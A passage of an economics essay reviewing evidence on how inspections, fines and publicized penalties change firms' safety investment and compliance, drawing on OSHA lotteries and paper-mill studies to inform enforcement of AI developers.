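# Inspection, Enforcement and AI Safety Spending: Evidence from Regulated Industries

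## How inspection is supposed to change what a firm spends

Regulatory enforcement is the work a public authority does to find out whether firms obey the rules and to penalise those that don't. It covers inspections, warnings, fines and, at the most severe, prosecution or the loss of a licence. Some regimes also use third-party audits, in which a body other than the firm or the regulator examines the firm's practices. Governments enforce rules on workplace safety, pollution and banking in these ways, usually with far fewer inspectors than premises to inspect.

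Economists have studied for more than half a century whether enforcement makes people obey the law. They have less often studied the narrower question of whether firms put more money into preventing harm when they expect inspection and punishment. A firm's precautionary investment is the money, staff time and equipment it devotes to lowering the chance or size of harm, such as a guard on a machine, a scrubber on a chimney or the salary of a bank's compliance officer. For companies that develop artificial intelligence, the equivalent is safety spending, such as the cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities before release.

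The question matters for AI because enforcement has barely begun. New laws single out frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the regulators who enforce these laws have few staff and differ in their powers. Factories, power plants and banks have been inspected for decades. How far their experience applies to AI depends on why enforcement works where it does, and economists have several theories about that.

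### The expected penalty

Most of the theory descends from *Crime and Punishment* by Becker (1974), an essay that the Chicago economist first published in 1968. Becker did without special theories of the criminal character. He supposed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility (how good the outcomes are for that person, weighted by how likely they are) exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If the offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing f in money, then

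expected utility = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y).

Raising p or f makes the offence less attractive. For someone who is risk neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff, the expression simplifies to Y − pf. Only pf then matters. This is the expected penalty, the chance of detection and punishment multiplied by the size of the punishment. A 1% chance of a $100 million fine and a 10% chance of a $10 million fine both give an expected penalty of $1 million.

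Catching offenders costs money, while a fine only transfers it, so a government facing risk-neutral offenders does best to cut the probability of conviction, p, almost to zero and raise the fine, f, to compensate. Becker saw this, but he also saw reasons it might fail. Data on seven felonies in American states suggested that offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment, which in his framework means that they like risk. Judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the penalty is severe. And a firm can't pay more than it owns, while legislators often cap fines far below that.

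The probability p is the chance that a violation is detected multiplied by the chance that a detected violation is punished. A regulator that finds every violation but punishes one in ten has a p of 10%. The chance of punishment depends on credibility, the degree to which firms believe that a detected violation will lead to a real penalty.

### From the penalty to the safety budget

Becker's offender makes a yes-or-no choice. A firm setting a safety budget picks an amount, and a small model shows how the expected penalty enters that choice. Let x be the firm's spending in millions of dollars, and suppose that the chance of an accident is 1/(1 + x): certain if the firm spends nothing, one in two if it spends $1 million, one in four at $3 million. An accident costs the firm L in losses of its own, such as wrecked equipment and departed customers. With probability p the regulator also catches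 the firm and fines it F. The firm then chooses x to minimise

x + (pF + L)/(1 + x).

An extra dollar of precaution is worth spending as long as it takes more than a dollar off the second term. The gains run out where (1 + x)² = pF + L, which gives

x = √(pF + L) − 1.

Take a fine of $100 million and private losses of $8 million.

| Chance of being caught (p) | Expected fine, $m (pF) | Spending, $m (x) | Chance of an accident |
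|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.8 | 35% |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 8% | 8 | 3 | 25% |
| 17% | 17 | 4 | 20% |

Even without a regulator, the firm spends $1.8 million because accidents cause it losses. How much enforcement adds depends heavily on that private loss, L. If L were $80 million instead of $8 million, raising p from 1% to 17% would increase spending by about a tenth, from $8 million to about $8.8 million, rather than doubling it as in the table. Extra detection also has diminishing returns. Raising spending from $2 million to $3 million takes seven more percentage points of detection, the next million takes nine, and the one after that takes eleven.

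I assumed the square root rather than estimating it from data, and no claim about real firms depends on it. Any curve on which accidents fall more and more slowly as spending rises gives the same direction of effect, with different numbers.

 

The model also assumes that firms are fined only after an accident. In practice, many inspectors fine firms for a missing guard or an unlocked valve before anyone gets hurt, which strengthens the incentive to buy precautions that inspectors can see.

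### What managers believe

Managers set the budget using their own estimate of p. Perceived enforcement intensity is what they believe about the chance of being caught and the penalty that would follow, and it can be far from the truth. If the regulator catches 17% of failures but managers think it catches 1%, the firm in the table spends $2 million instead of $4 million. Extra inspectors don't raise spending until managers learn that the chance of being caught has gone up.

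Managers are usually unsure of p as well. Suppose they think it equally likely that the regulator is strict and catches 15% of failures, or lax and catches 1%. The average is 8%, and a firm that goes by averages spends $3 million, the same as one that knows p is 8%. If the regulator then catches the firm, managers conclude that it is probably strict, their estimate of p rises to about 14%, and spending rises to $3.7 million. If a failure goes unnoticed, their estimate falls to about 7.5% and spending to $2.9 million. A firm that already knew p would have no reason to react to either event, so an inspection should change budgets most where managers know least about the regulator. Managers who dislike unknown odds may also give more weight to the strict case and spend nearly $3.8 million from the start.

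*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) tested whether people read a higher fine as a sign of closer monitoring. It studied 675 people, most of them students, in groups of three. In each group, one participant could take 1,500 points (about €9) that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another paid to set the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%. The potential taker saw the size of the sanction and had to guess the chance of detection.

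When a participant had chosen the sanction, enforcers set higher detection at higher sanctions, but takers' average guess about detection rose by only about three percentage points between the mildest sanction and the harshest. This was true in each of the two arrangements where a person chose the sanction. About a third of the takers thought a harsher sanction meant more detection and another third thought it meant less, so their guesses largely cancelled out. Taking still fell as sanctions rose, so the fine worked directly, without changing what people believed about detection. A company with lawyers and years of dealings with its regulator ought to guess better than a student playing once for €9, though a company facing a new regulator has less of that advantage.

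### Harrington's puzzle

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington examined a pattern that conflicts with this account. *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper on the same problem, breaks it into three parts: the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violators it found, the expected penalty for those it did pursue was small compared with the cost of compliance, and firms still complied a significant portion of the time. Under the formula above, a firm facing such a small pF should spend little more than it would for its own sake.

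Harrington's answer was that regulators treat past violators more harshly. In his model, the regulator keeps two lists. Firms on the lenient list face few inspections and small fines. If the regulator catches one violating the rules, it moves that firm to the strict list, which has more inspections and bigger fines. A firm on the strict list that passes an inspection has some chance of returning to the lenient one. The penalty for a violation therefore includes time on the strict list, and the reward for complying includes the chance of leaving it.

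The laboratory test in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) used a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 on the lenient list, and a 50% chance and a fine of 300 on the strict list. Obeying costs 200 a period, and the game has a 10% chance of ending each period. A strict-list firm that looks only one period ahead should violate, since the expected fine is 150. For a firm that looks further ahead, violating on the strict list until the game ends costs an average of 1,500. If nine in ten firms that pass an inspection return to the lenient list, a firm that obeys has a 45% chance of returning each period, and violating there costs an average of 10 a period. Obeying on the strict list and violating on the lenient one then costs about 880 in all. Harrington calls this extra incentive to obey leverage. If the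 chance of release falls to one in ten, the cost of obeying rises to about 1,740, and the firm is better off violating.

With these numbers, the model has the odd result that firms obey only when they are not in good standing. A typical firm cycles between the lists and obeys a little under a third of the time, which is still more than in the one-period calculation, where it never obeys.

Cason and Gangadharan's 114 undergraduates behaved roughly this way. In the high-release version, theory predicts that nobody on the lenient list would obey and everybody on the strict list would. The actual rates were 11% and 63%, so leverage increased compliance, but by less than theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan also cite a study of American pulp and paper mills by the economist Eric Helland, who found that mills caught in violation were inspected more often for the next one or two quarters. This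 matches Harrington's strict list, except that the mills stayed on it only briefly. Economists have also estimated how escalating penalties affect investment by mills and other plants under the US Clean Air Act.

Norwegian enforcement records seemed to fit Harrington's puzzle, with less than one inspection a year, few fines for detected violators and few serious violations. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) separated minor violations from serious ones and found that enforcement against minor violations was lax and that they were common. The working-paper version, *A dissolving paradox*, concludes that this fits the standard theory well and that nobody had properly documented the puzzle. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's theoretical answer to the puzzle relies on assuming that all firms are identical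 and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Without those assumptions, the results may not hold. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation, in which the agency overlooks some violations in exchange for better behaviour elsewhere.

Escalation is probably part of why firms obey weak regulators. Norway suggests that some of the obedience was never there.

### When higher fines mean fewer inspections

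So far, the regulator has kept the inspection probability p fixed. Real inspectors have limited time and prefer to go where they expect to find violations, which makes enforcement a game between inspector and firm. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, criticized economists for treating the police as a risk to plan around and ignoring that the police also plan their actions.

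In the inspection game, a firm gains g by violating and pays F if the inspector catches it. The inspector pays k to inspect and gets a reward r for finding a violation. If the firm always obeyed, the inspector would stop inspecting, the firm would then violate, and the inspector would start again, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. In equilibrium both sides randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. The firm violates with probability k/r and the inspector inspects with probability g/F.

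The fine affects only the inspection rate. Doubling the fine halves inspections and leaves violations unchanged. The expected penalty is (g/F) × F = g, whatever the fine. If a legislature raises F from $100 million to $200 million and the regulator lets p fall from 8% to 4%, the firm still spends $3 million on safety.

The result rests on the strong assumption that the regulator can't commit to an inspection rate. As Franckx (2002) recounts in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen pointed out that ordinary deterrence returns if the regulator announces a rate and sticks to it, even after a run of clean inspections. Franckx kept the no-commitment assumption but let the firm choose among several levels of spending on, for example, pollution abatement or workplace safety. When the firm is indifferent between two levels, the inspection rate equals the money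 it saves at the lower level divided by the extra fine it risks there. If the saving is $2 million and the extra fine is $20 million, the regulator inspects 10% of the time. If the extra fine rises to $40 million, the rate falls to 5%. Small changes in the fine therefore affect only how often the regulator inspects. A large enough change can alter which levels the firm is choosing between, and so change what it spends.

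In the laboratory, people behave somewhere between what the two theories predict. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, let 196 participants in Leipzig steal from one another and paid inspectors for each theft they uncovered. The gain from a theft was 5 points, and the punishment was 6 in some rounds and 25 in others. Game theory predicts that the higher punishment would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. Inspections fell by less than that, and theft fell too. Friehe and colleagues, by contrast, found that enforcers inspected more when the fine was higher. Their enforcers earned nothing for catching anyone, so their motive, perhaps dislike of people who take from a charity, didn't weaken as the fine grew. Whether a real agency inspects more or less when fines rise may depend on what its staff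 gain from an inspection. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) revisits the problem using evolutionary game theory.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

Inspection can change a firm's behaviour in two ways. Specific deterrence is the change after the firm itself is inspected or punished. General deterrence is the change caused by the threat of inspection or by seeing others punished. In *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Shimshack (2007) links general deterrence to the regulator's reputation and finds suggestive but not conclusive evidence that this reputation fades over time.

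Comparing firms that get many inspections with firms that get few is a misleading way to measure either, because regulators choose which firms to inspect. Suppose dangerous plants have ten injuries a year and safe ones have two, inspectors visit only the dangerous plants, and each visit cuts injuries by a fifth. Inspected plants will then have eight injuries a year and the rest will have two, so inspections will appear to cause injuries even though they prevent them. Following the same plant over time can make inspections look more effective than they are. If inspectors come after an unusually bad year, the next year will tend to be better whether they came or not.

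Random assignment removes the problem. If a lottery decides which plants are inspected, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce is the effect of the inspection. Regulators rarely run lotteries, so researchers also look for natural experiments, in which chance or an unrelated rule exposes some firms to more enforcement than otherwise similar firms. For example, a law may cover only companies with 50 or more employees, and a firm with 51 is much like a firm with 49. The researcher has to argue that nothing else changes at that threshold, and the argument is sometimes weak.

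Randomly choosing which plants to inspect is a good way to measure specific deterrence, the effect of a visit on the plant visited. But even a perfect lottery can miss general deterrence, the effect of the threat of inspection on all plants. Managers of unvisited plants still know that inspectors exist. If the threat alone keeps everyone careful, visited and unvisited plants will look the same, and the measured effect will be near zero even though the system works very well. To measure general deterrence, a researcher needs to compare whole groups of firms that face different threats.

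### Spending, compliance and harm

Studies of enforcement measure different outcomes, which matters for a question about budgets because the same change in enforcement can affect spending, accidents and compliance by different amounts. In the table above, raising p from 1% to 17% doubles spending and cuts the chance of an accident by 40%. If the law required $3 million of precautions, the firm would start complying around the middle of that range, and further increases in p would not change its compliance record.

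Literature reviews mostly agree that enforcement improves compliance and reduces harm. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) found consistent evidence that enforcement reduces later violations, at the targeted firm and at others, and that it cuts emissions. *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Shimshack, 2014) describes environmental laws as largely nonbinding guidance where nobody monitors or enforces them. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Alm and Shimshack), which also draws on tax and workplace safety, agrees that deterrence is important but argues that it has limits and can't fully explain how firms behave.

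None of those verdicts is about spending. When emissions fall after an inspection, the plant may have bought a new scrubber, started running the old one properly, or made less of its product. Only the first is clearly precautionary investment. Spending can also rise without reducing harm, because a firm can spend on getting through inspections. *Endogenous Inspectability* (Heyes, 1994) describes plants that set up "sanitised areas", clean but operationally useless, for inspectors to find. The cost of building one could appear as environmental spending in the firm's accounts, even though it would reduce no pollution.

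## Randomly assigned safety inspections in American workplaces

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces for inspection by lottery from 1996 to 2006. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also used a lottery in a programme that began in 1999. Economists have used both lotteries to measure specific deterrence, the effect of an inspection on later safety at the inspected workplace.

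Earlier evidence was mixed. Papers from 1979 and 1991 found no relation between OSHA inspections and injuries, while most later ones found that injuries fell. Levine (2012), a Berkeley economist, reviewed this literature in testimony to a congressional committee and noted that none of the studies used random assignment. Most of them also relied on the injury logs that OSHA requires employers to keep. Inspectors tell employers to improve badly kept logs, so recorded injuries can rise even if actual injuries do not. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

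### California's random inspections

Cal/OSHA picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 controls. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees, and the average was 34 employees. Each control came from the same industry and region as an inspected firm, and was the closest in size if there were several candidates. The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, the insurance records for medical bills and lost wages, because an inspection gives nobody a reason to report claims differently.

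| Outcome | Estimated change after inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, is about 2% to 16% for the 9.4% fall in injuries. Inspections almost certainly reduced injuries, then, but the reduction could be trivial or as large as one injury in six. The interval for the 26% fall in costs is wider, about 8% to 40%, probably because a few severe injuries make up much of the bill at a firm with 34 employees. The paper's table gives these intervals as percentages, while its abstract gives them as −0.177 to −0.021 and −0.513 to −0.083, which are evidently logarithms. Claims averaged $25,253 a year per firm, so a 26%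 fall saved the firm and its insurer about $6,600 a year, with an interval of about $2,000 to $10,000. There was some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the economists studied.

The study found no evidence that inspections hurt the firms. About 18 of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 23 of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Credit ratings didn't worsen either. But the sales figures are so noisy that the study could have missed a 5% drop in sales.

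The study's weak point is its control group. Levine and colleagues didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew names, so they couldn't compare the firms it picked with those it passed over. For this reason, a US Department of Labor review rated the study's evidence of causation as moderate. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit, and the control group may include a few that they skipped. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias unlikely.

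The study also leaves out general deterrence, as Levine told the committee, so California's programme may have prevented more injuries than the 9.4% implies.

### The federal lottery

OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme sent inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates. Each year the agency surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and ranked them by their rate of injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer. The worst 3,500 or so went on a primary list, and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. Sites on the primary list averaged 12.8 such injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 across the private sector. If a local office couldn't inspect every site on its list, it entered the number it could manage, and software chose that many at random.

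*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses the lists from 2001 to 2010. Its sample includes both the 6,977 cases in which the software picked a site and the 9,164 in which it passed one over. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep a worker off the job for at least a day) over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

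Within four years, inspectors had visited 78% of the sites the lottery picked. They had also visited 28% of the sites it didn't pick, often because a site came up again on a later list. The simple difference between the two groups therefore captures only about half the effect of a visit, and the 9% estimate is adjusted for this.

Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped fund the research, gives a more cautious account. The economists had registered their method in advance, after running 500 simulations with made-up inspection assignments to find the specifications that most reliably showed no effect when there was none. By that method, being selected in the lottery cut serious injuries by 3% over four years, and an actual visit cut them by 4%, or 0.8 injuries. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a result like this about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures called the evidence highly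 suggestive but not yet strong. The 4% is not adjusted for the passed-over sites that inspectors later visited, but dividing the 3% by the gap in inspection rates (80% against 24%) gives only a little over 5%. The longer follow-up and other choices in the analysis must account for the rest of the gap with the 9% estimate. A method fixed in advance leaves less room for luck, so the true effect may well be below 9%.

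The federal study's second weakness, which the California study did not share, is that employers reported the injuries themselves. Inspectors told managers that they had come because of a high injury rate. A manager might respond by keeping better records, or by hiding injuries to stay off the next inspection list. Johnson and colleagues focused on serious injuries, which employers report more accurately, and checked their results by leaving out every site that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping.

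Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared sites just above the injury-rate cutoff for an inspection list with sites just below it, which were far less likely to be inspected, rather than relying on random assignment. They also found that inspections reduced the rate of serious cases. There is now little reason to doubt that inspections prevent injuries at the sites inspectors visit, though they probably reduce injuries there by less than a tenth.

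That is still a good return for the agency. A visit cost OSHA about $3,400. Johnson and colleagues put the total cost of a serious injury to employers, workers and everyone else at $53,529, so 2.4 fewer injuries are worth about $128,000. Even 0.8 fewer, the number in the foundation's account, are worth about $43,000. Neither figure subtracts what the employer spent to make the workplace safer.

OSHA could also have prevented more injuries with the same number of visits. Johnson and colleagues trained one machine-learning model to predict how many serious injuries each site would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent. They tested both on sites not used in training. Sending inspectors where the second model predicted they would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many as OSHA's program did, and sending them where the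 first predicted the most injuries did nearly as well. They valued the gain at up to $850 million over the decade. OSHA ranked sites by their injury rate in a single year, which can be inflated by one bad year and doesn't account for how many people work at the site. Targeting based on predictions might lose some of its advantage once firms understood it, since managers who knew they were unlikely to be inspected could put less effort into safety.

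### What changed inside the firms

Neither lottery study measured what firms spent on safety. Toffel said of the Californian inspections that "they didn't cost firms enough that we could detect it", in an announcement that Capital & Main carried in 2012. But by Levine's figures, the average firm's payroll was around $2.3 million a year, so the interval for payroll runs from a cut of about $46,000 to an increase of about $69,000. A firm could have hired a full-time safety officer without the study detecting it, and a new machine guard wouldn't appear in payroll at all.

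In the federal programme, inspectors arrived unannounced, walked through the site looking for hazards, and then met the managers to discuss violations and the strengths and weaknesses of the firm's safety system. If they had found violations, OSHA issued a citation a few weeks later, usually with a fine. It often reduced the fine if the firm fixed the problem at once, which directly rewarded investment in precautions. But the visit also gave firms free advice and drew managers' attention to safety, which some may not have thought about for years.

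Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, suggest another reason for improvement. Because inspections are rare, a visit may lead managers to think another is more likely than they had assumed. The simple model of a safety budget predicts this change in perceived enforcement intensity. They also found that an inspection at one site lowered the rate of serious injuries at the company's other sites by 2.2% over the next four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same OSHA region.

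Inspectors had not visited the sister sites, so the improvement there can't come from hazards they spotted in person. Fear of penalties would explain it well. OSHA can treat a violation as a repeat offence if it cited another site of the same company under the same standard in the previous three years, and from 2003 a serious violation at one site gave the company's other sites higher priority for inspection. Head office may also have written new procedures for every site. The economists expected such know-how to spread most between sites in the same industry, but the effect was no stronger there, which is some evidence against this explanation. The 7.7% improvement at sister sites is suspiciously large, though, given that inspected sites themselves improved by 9% at most. The economists detected no improvement at other companies' workplaces nearby, although Johnson has found that OSHA press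 releases about fines improve compliance at neighbouring firms.

The effect of fines is harder to determine, because both studies of randomly assigned inspections report the average effect of a visit, whether or not a penalty followed. Amelia Haviland and colleagues found in 2010 that inspections with higher fines were followed by larger improvements in safety. But plants that receive higher fines also tend to have more to fix, so the fines may not be the cause.

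In *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (2025), Boston University economist Watson studied how fines affect businesses by matching plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that it inspected but didn't fine. Relative to the unfined plants, employment rose by about 5% and the chance of closure halved at plants fined less than $100 per worker. At plants fined more, employment fell by about 1% and the chance of closure rose by 70%.

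Watson's explanation is that managers misjudge both the chance of an inspection and the payoff from safety, so they neglect some precautions that would pay for themselves. Protecting construction workers from lead mostly means laundering their clothes, and the average fine for lead violations is $12 per worker. Protecting them from methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, takes air filtration that costs $4,000 to $9,000 a unit, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. On this account, enforcing the lead rule leads firms to a saving they had overlooked, while enforcing the solvent rule costs them money. That might also explain why the Californian study found no overall effect on firms, since gains at some would offset losses at others. Watson's data, like the lottery studies', don't include safety spending. A plant with no violations may also simply be better run than one with a few.

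### How rarely inspectors come

OSHA's resources have shrunk since the lotteries. In *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows*, Gaulin (2026) reports figures from the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, of 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces. Federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit every workplace under its jurisdiction once, so the average chance of a visit is about 0.5% a year.

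OSHA lost more than 180 inspectors between September 2024 and September 2025 and is trying to fill 180 vacancies, according to Mondaq's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*. Bloomberg Law's *Warren Probes Work Safety Agency Over Enforcement Decline* (2026) describes data that Senator Elizabeth Warren obtained in confidence. They show 20% fewer inspections from April to September 2025 than a year earlier, and more than 40% fewer citations for willful violations, the most serious kind. FastDOL (2026), a newsletter that tracks enforcement data, finds that federal inspections fell by 13.5% over the same months, while state agencies carried out 5.3% more. It also finds that the share of federal inspections that OSHA starts on its own initiative, rather than in response to a complaint or accident, dropped from 45.1% to 39.6% after October 2025. These are the inspections that a firm without complaints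 or accidents has to worry about.

Watson's model shows how little a fine can do at such odds. Suppose that a precaution costs a firm c more than it saves, that an inspector comes with probability p, and that the inspector both fines the firm F and makes it take the precaution anyway. The firm does better to act in advance only if

F ≥ c(1 − p)/p.

Watson's draft inverts the ratio in its formula for the best fine, which would make the necessary fine smaller as inspections became rarer. With the ratio corrected, the fine must be 190 times the net cost when the probability of inspection is 1 in 191. The average OSHA fine is about $5,000, so it would justify a net cost of only $26.

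The most dangerous workplaces were much more likely to be inspected. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA used a lottery to select about 61% of the sites on its primary list and 13% of those on its secondary list, and inspectors eventually visited about four in five of the selected sites. A site on the primary list therefore had roughly an even chance of a visit, and at even odds a $5,000 fine justifies a net cost of up to $5,000. But OSHA didn't tell managers that their site was on the list until an inspector arrived.

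## How news of another firm's fine changes behaviour

Managers who can't see a regulator's inspection list can still learn from the news that it has fined another firm. They then know that inspectors are at work and what a violation may cost. If their own firms become safer or cleaner as a result, the cause must be what the managers believe or fear, because the regulator has done nothing to those firms. Such firms provide the most direct evidence on perceived enforcement intensity. The main studies measured safety violations at American workplaces and pollution from American paper mills, but not what the firms spent.

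### OSHA's press releases

Until 2009, OSHA's regional offices decided for themselves whether to tell the press about a fine, and some almost never did. That May, headquarters told them to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. About one inspection in a hundred led to penalties that large. The releases described the violations and the fine, and went to local newspapers and the trade press. David Michaels, who became head of OSHA that December, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

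The cutoff created a natural experiment. A plant fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was supposed to get a press release. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so firms had no reason to negotiate their fines down to just below it. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared inspectors' findings over the next three years at workplaces near a plant just above the cutoff with their findings near a plant just below it, looking only at workplaces in the same sector as the plant.

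The regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit within 5 km of a plant just above the cutoff. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per visit, which is a 73% fall from the average of 2.3.

| Distance from the fined plant | Fewer violations per inspection | Approximate 95% range | Fall |
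|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 1.68 | 0.4 to 2.9 | 73% |
| Up to 10 km | 0.84 | 0.0 to 1.6 | 37% |
| Up to 25 km | 0.81 | 0.3 to 1.4 | 37% |
| Up to 50 km | 0.66 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 30% |

The 73% estimate is the least reliable, though it has attracted the most attention. Its range runs from a fall in violations of about a fifth to a fall of more than 100%, which is impossible. The estimates for wider areas draw on many more inspections, and a fall of roughly a third is easier to believe.

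The news fairly clearly had some effect. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) tested arbitrary cutoffs and found no change in neighbours' violations at any of them. Workplaces in other sectors didn't respond either. Between 2002 and 2008, when only New England and the Southeast had adopted the $40,000 rule, a fine above $40,000 improved neighbours' compliance in those two regions and nowhere else.

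The evidence on injuries is much weaker. Johnson counted the inspections prompted by a death or a multiple hospitalisation, and concludes that neighbouring firms had fewer injuries. He may well be right about the direction, but these accidents are rare and some of the estimates are impossibly large. In the online appendix to his paper, he estimates that a press release in areas with strong unions led to 0.94 fewer such accidents per group of neighbours, when the average group had only 0.36.

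Johnson also estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The appendix figures reproduce this number. In the three years after a typical fine near the cutoff, OSHA made about 340 inspections of same-sector workplaces within 50 km, and after a press release each inspection found about 30% fewer violations. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, uses the benchmark that an inspection cuts violations at the inspected site by 48%. One press release therefore has the same estimated effect as 340 × 0.30/0.48, or about 210, inspections.

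That calculation leaves out workplaces that nobody inspected, so 210 could be too low. But the uncertainty in the 30% alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 55 to about 370. It is also based on violations, not injuries. The lottery studies found that an inspection prevents less than a tenth of injuries at the site, far less than the 48% for violations, so many of the violations that disappear after a visit can't have been causing many injuries. The same is probably true of the violations that disappear after a press release.

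### Fear of the newspaper or fear of the inspector

A press release could lead managers to think an OSHA inspection is more likely than they had assumed. They could also learn from it that a fine now comes with an article in the local paper, which their workers and customers will read.

Johnson favours fear of bad publicity as the explanation, mainly because the effect depended on union strength. A press release cut violations within 10 km by about 1.8 per inspection, from an average of 2.4, where unions were common, but had no measurable effect where they were rare. The same split appears between states without and with right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers covered by a union contract decline to pay dues. On this reading, workers with bargaining power can use bad press to demand safer conditions or higher pay, so managers fix hazards to avoid it.

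Unions can also pass on news of a fine and help workers complain to OSHA, and complaints prompted about a fifth of its inspections in those years. Managers in heavily unionised counties therefore have good reason to think an inspection is likely, so the union result fits both explanations.

Johnson's appendix contains two more tests, but neither is conclusive. The first covers the plants named in the press releases. Their managers had just been through an inspection, so the release could have taught them little about enforcement, yet inspectors later found fewer violations there than at plants with nearly the same fine and no release. This result is based on fewer than 500 repeat inspections, and when visits that followed complaints or accidents are excluded, the gap shrinks by more than half and could easily be due to chance.

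The second test is whether managers used the releases to find out what inspectors were looking for. If they did, they should have fixed the kinds of violation described in the release first. Those fell by 0.22 per inspection, and so did all other kinds combined. Johnson took a similar pattern in the draft as evidence against learning. But the kinds in the release were already less common, so the same drop was 25% for them and 15% for the others. If anything, that is slight evidence for learning, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

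How long the effect lasted is more informative. If managers had raised their estimate of the chance of inspection, they should have lowered it again when no inspector came. But violations near plants above the cutoff were lower by 0.42 per inspection in the first six months and by 0.50 in the third year. This persistence fits a lasting fear of publicity, but it also fits firms keeping guard rails in place once they had installed them.

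I think fear of publicity is probably part of the explanation, but Johnson overstates the case against another one, that firms raise their estimate of the chance of being caught. The difference matters to a regulator because publicity can deter firms even when inspectors are few and fines are low, provided that someone who can punish the firm reads the news.

### One fine in a state full of paper mills

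Researchers can learn more about the regulator's reputation from paper mills, because state agencies do most of the enforcing and a fine in one state is weak evidence about the agency in a neighbouring state. The mills also report their discharges every month, so researchers can see violations without waiting for an inspection.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied discharges of two pollutants from 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The pollutants were suspended solids and organic waste that uses up the oxygen in a river. Inspectors visited each mill about once a year, but regulators issued only 24 fines for 423 violations, or about one for every 18. The fines averaged $48,000, so the expected penalty was small, at about $2,700 per violation.

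When a state fined one mill, the chance of a violation at any mill in that state fell by an average of 64% over the following year. The drop for the fined mill itself was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Each regulator had about nine mills in the sample, so nearly all of the improvement came from mills that hadn't been fined.

Whether a regulator issued a fine mattered much more than how large the fine was. A 1% larger fine was associated with 0.11% fewer violations, so doubling a fine would cut violations by only about another 7%. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by less than a fine did.

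This pattern suggests that the fine worked mainly by making the threat of punishment credible. Where a state punishes one violation in 18, a manager may reasonably wonder whether it will punish violations at all. A single fine shows every mill in the state that it will, and the exact amount has little further effect.

This result calls for caution because it depends on only 24 fines by eight regulators, which were not assigned at random. A state that starts fining mills may have new leadership that is also pressing them in other ways. Mills would still be responding to the regulator's reputation, but the result would overstate the effect of a fine alone. Mills might also have responded by falsifying their reports. Shimshack and Ward checked for this by comparing months with an inspector on site to months without one, and found no sign that mills reported differently, even in the year after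 a fine. Employees can also go to prison for false reporting, which gives them a reason to avoid it.

Violations were also rare to begin with, at about one in 80 monthly readings, so a two-thirds cut prevents fewer than one violation per hundred readings.

### Cutting pollution that was already legal

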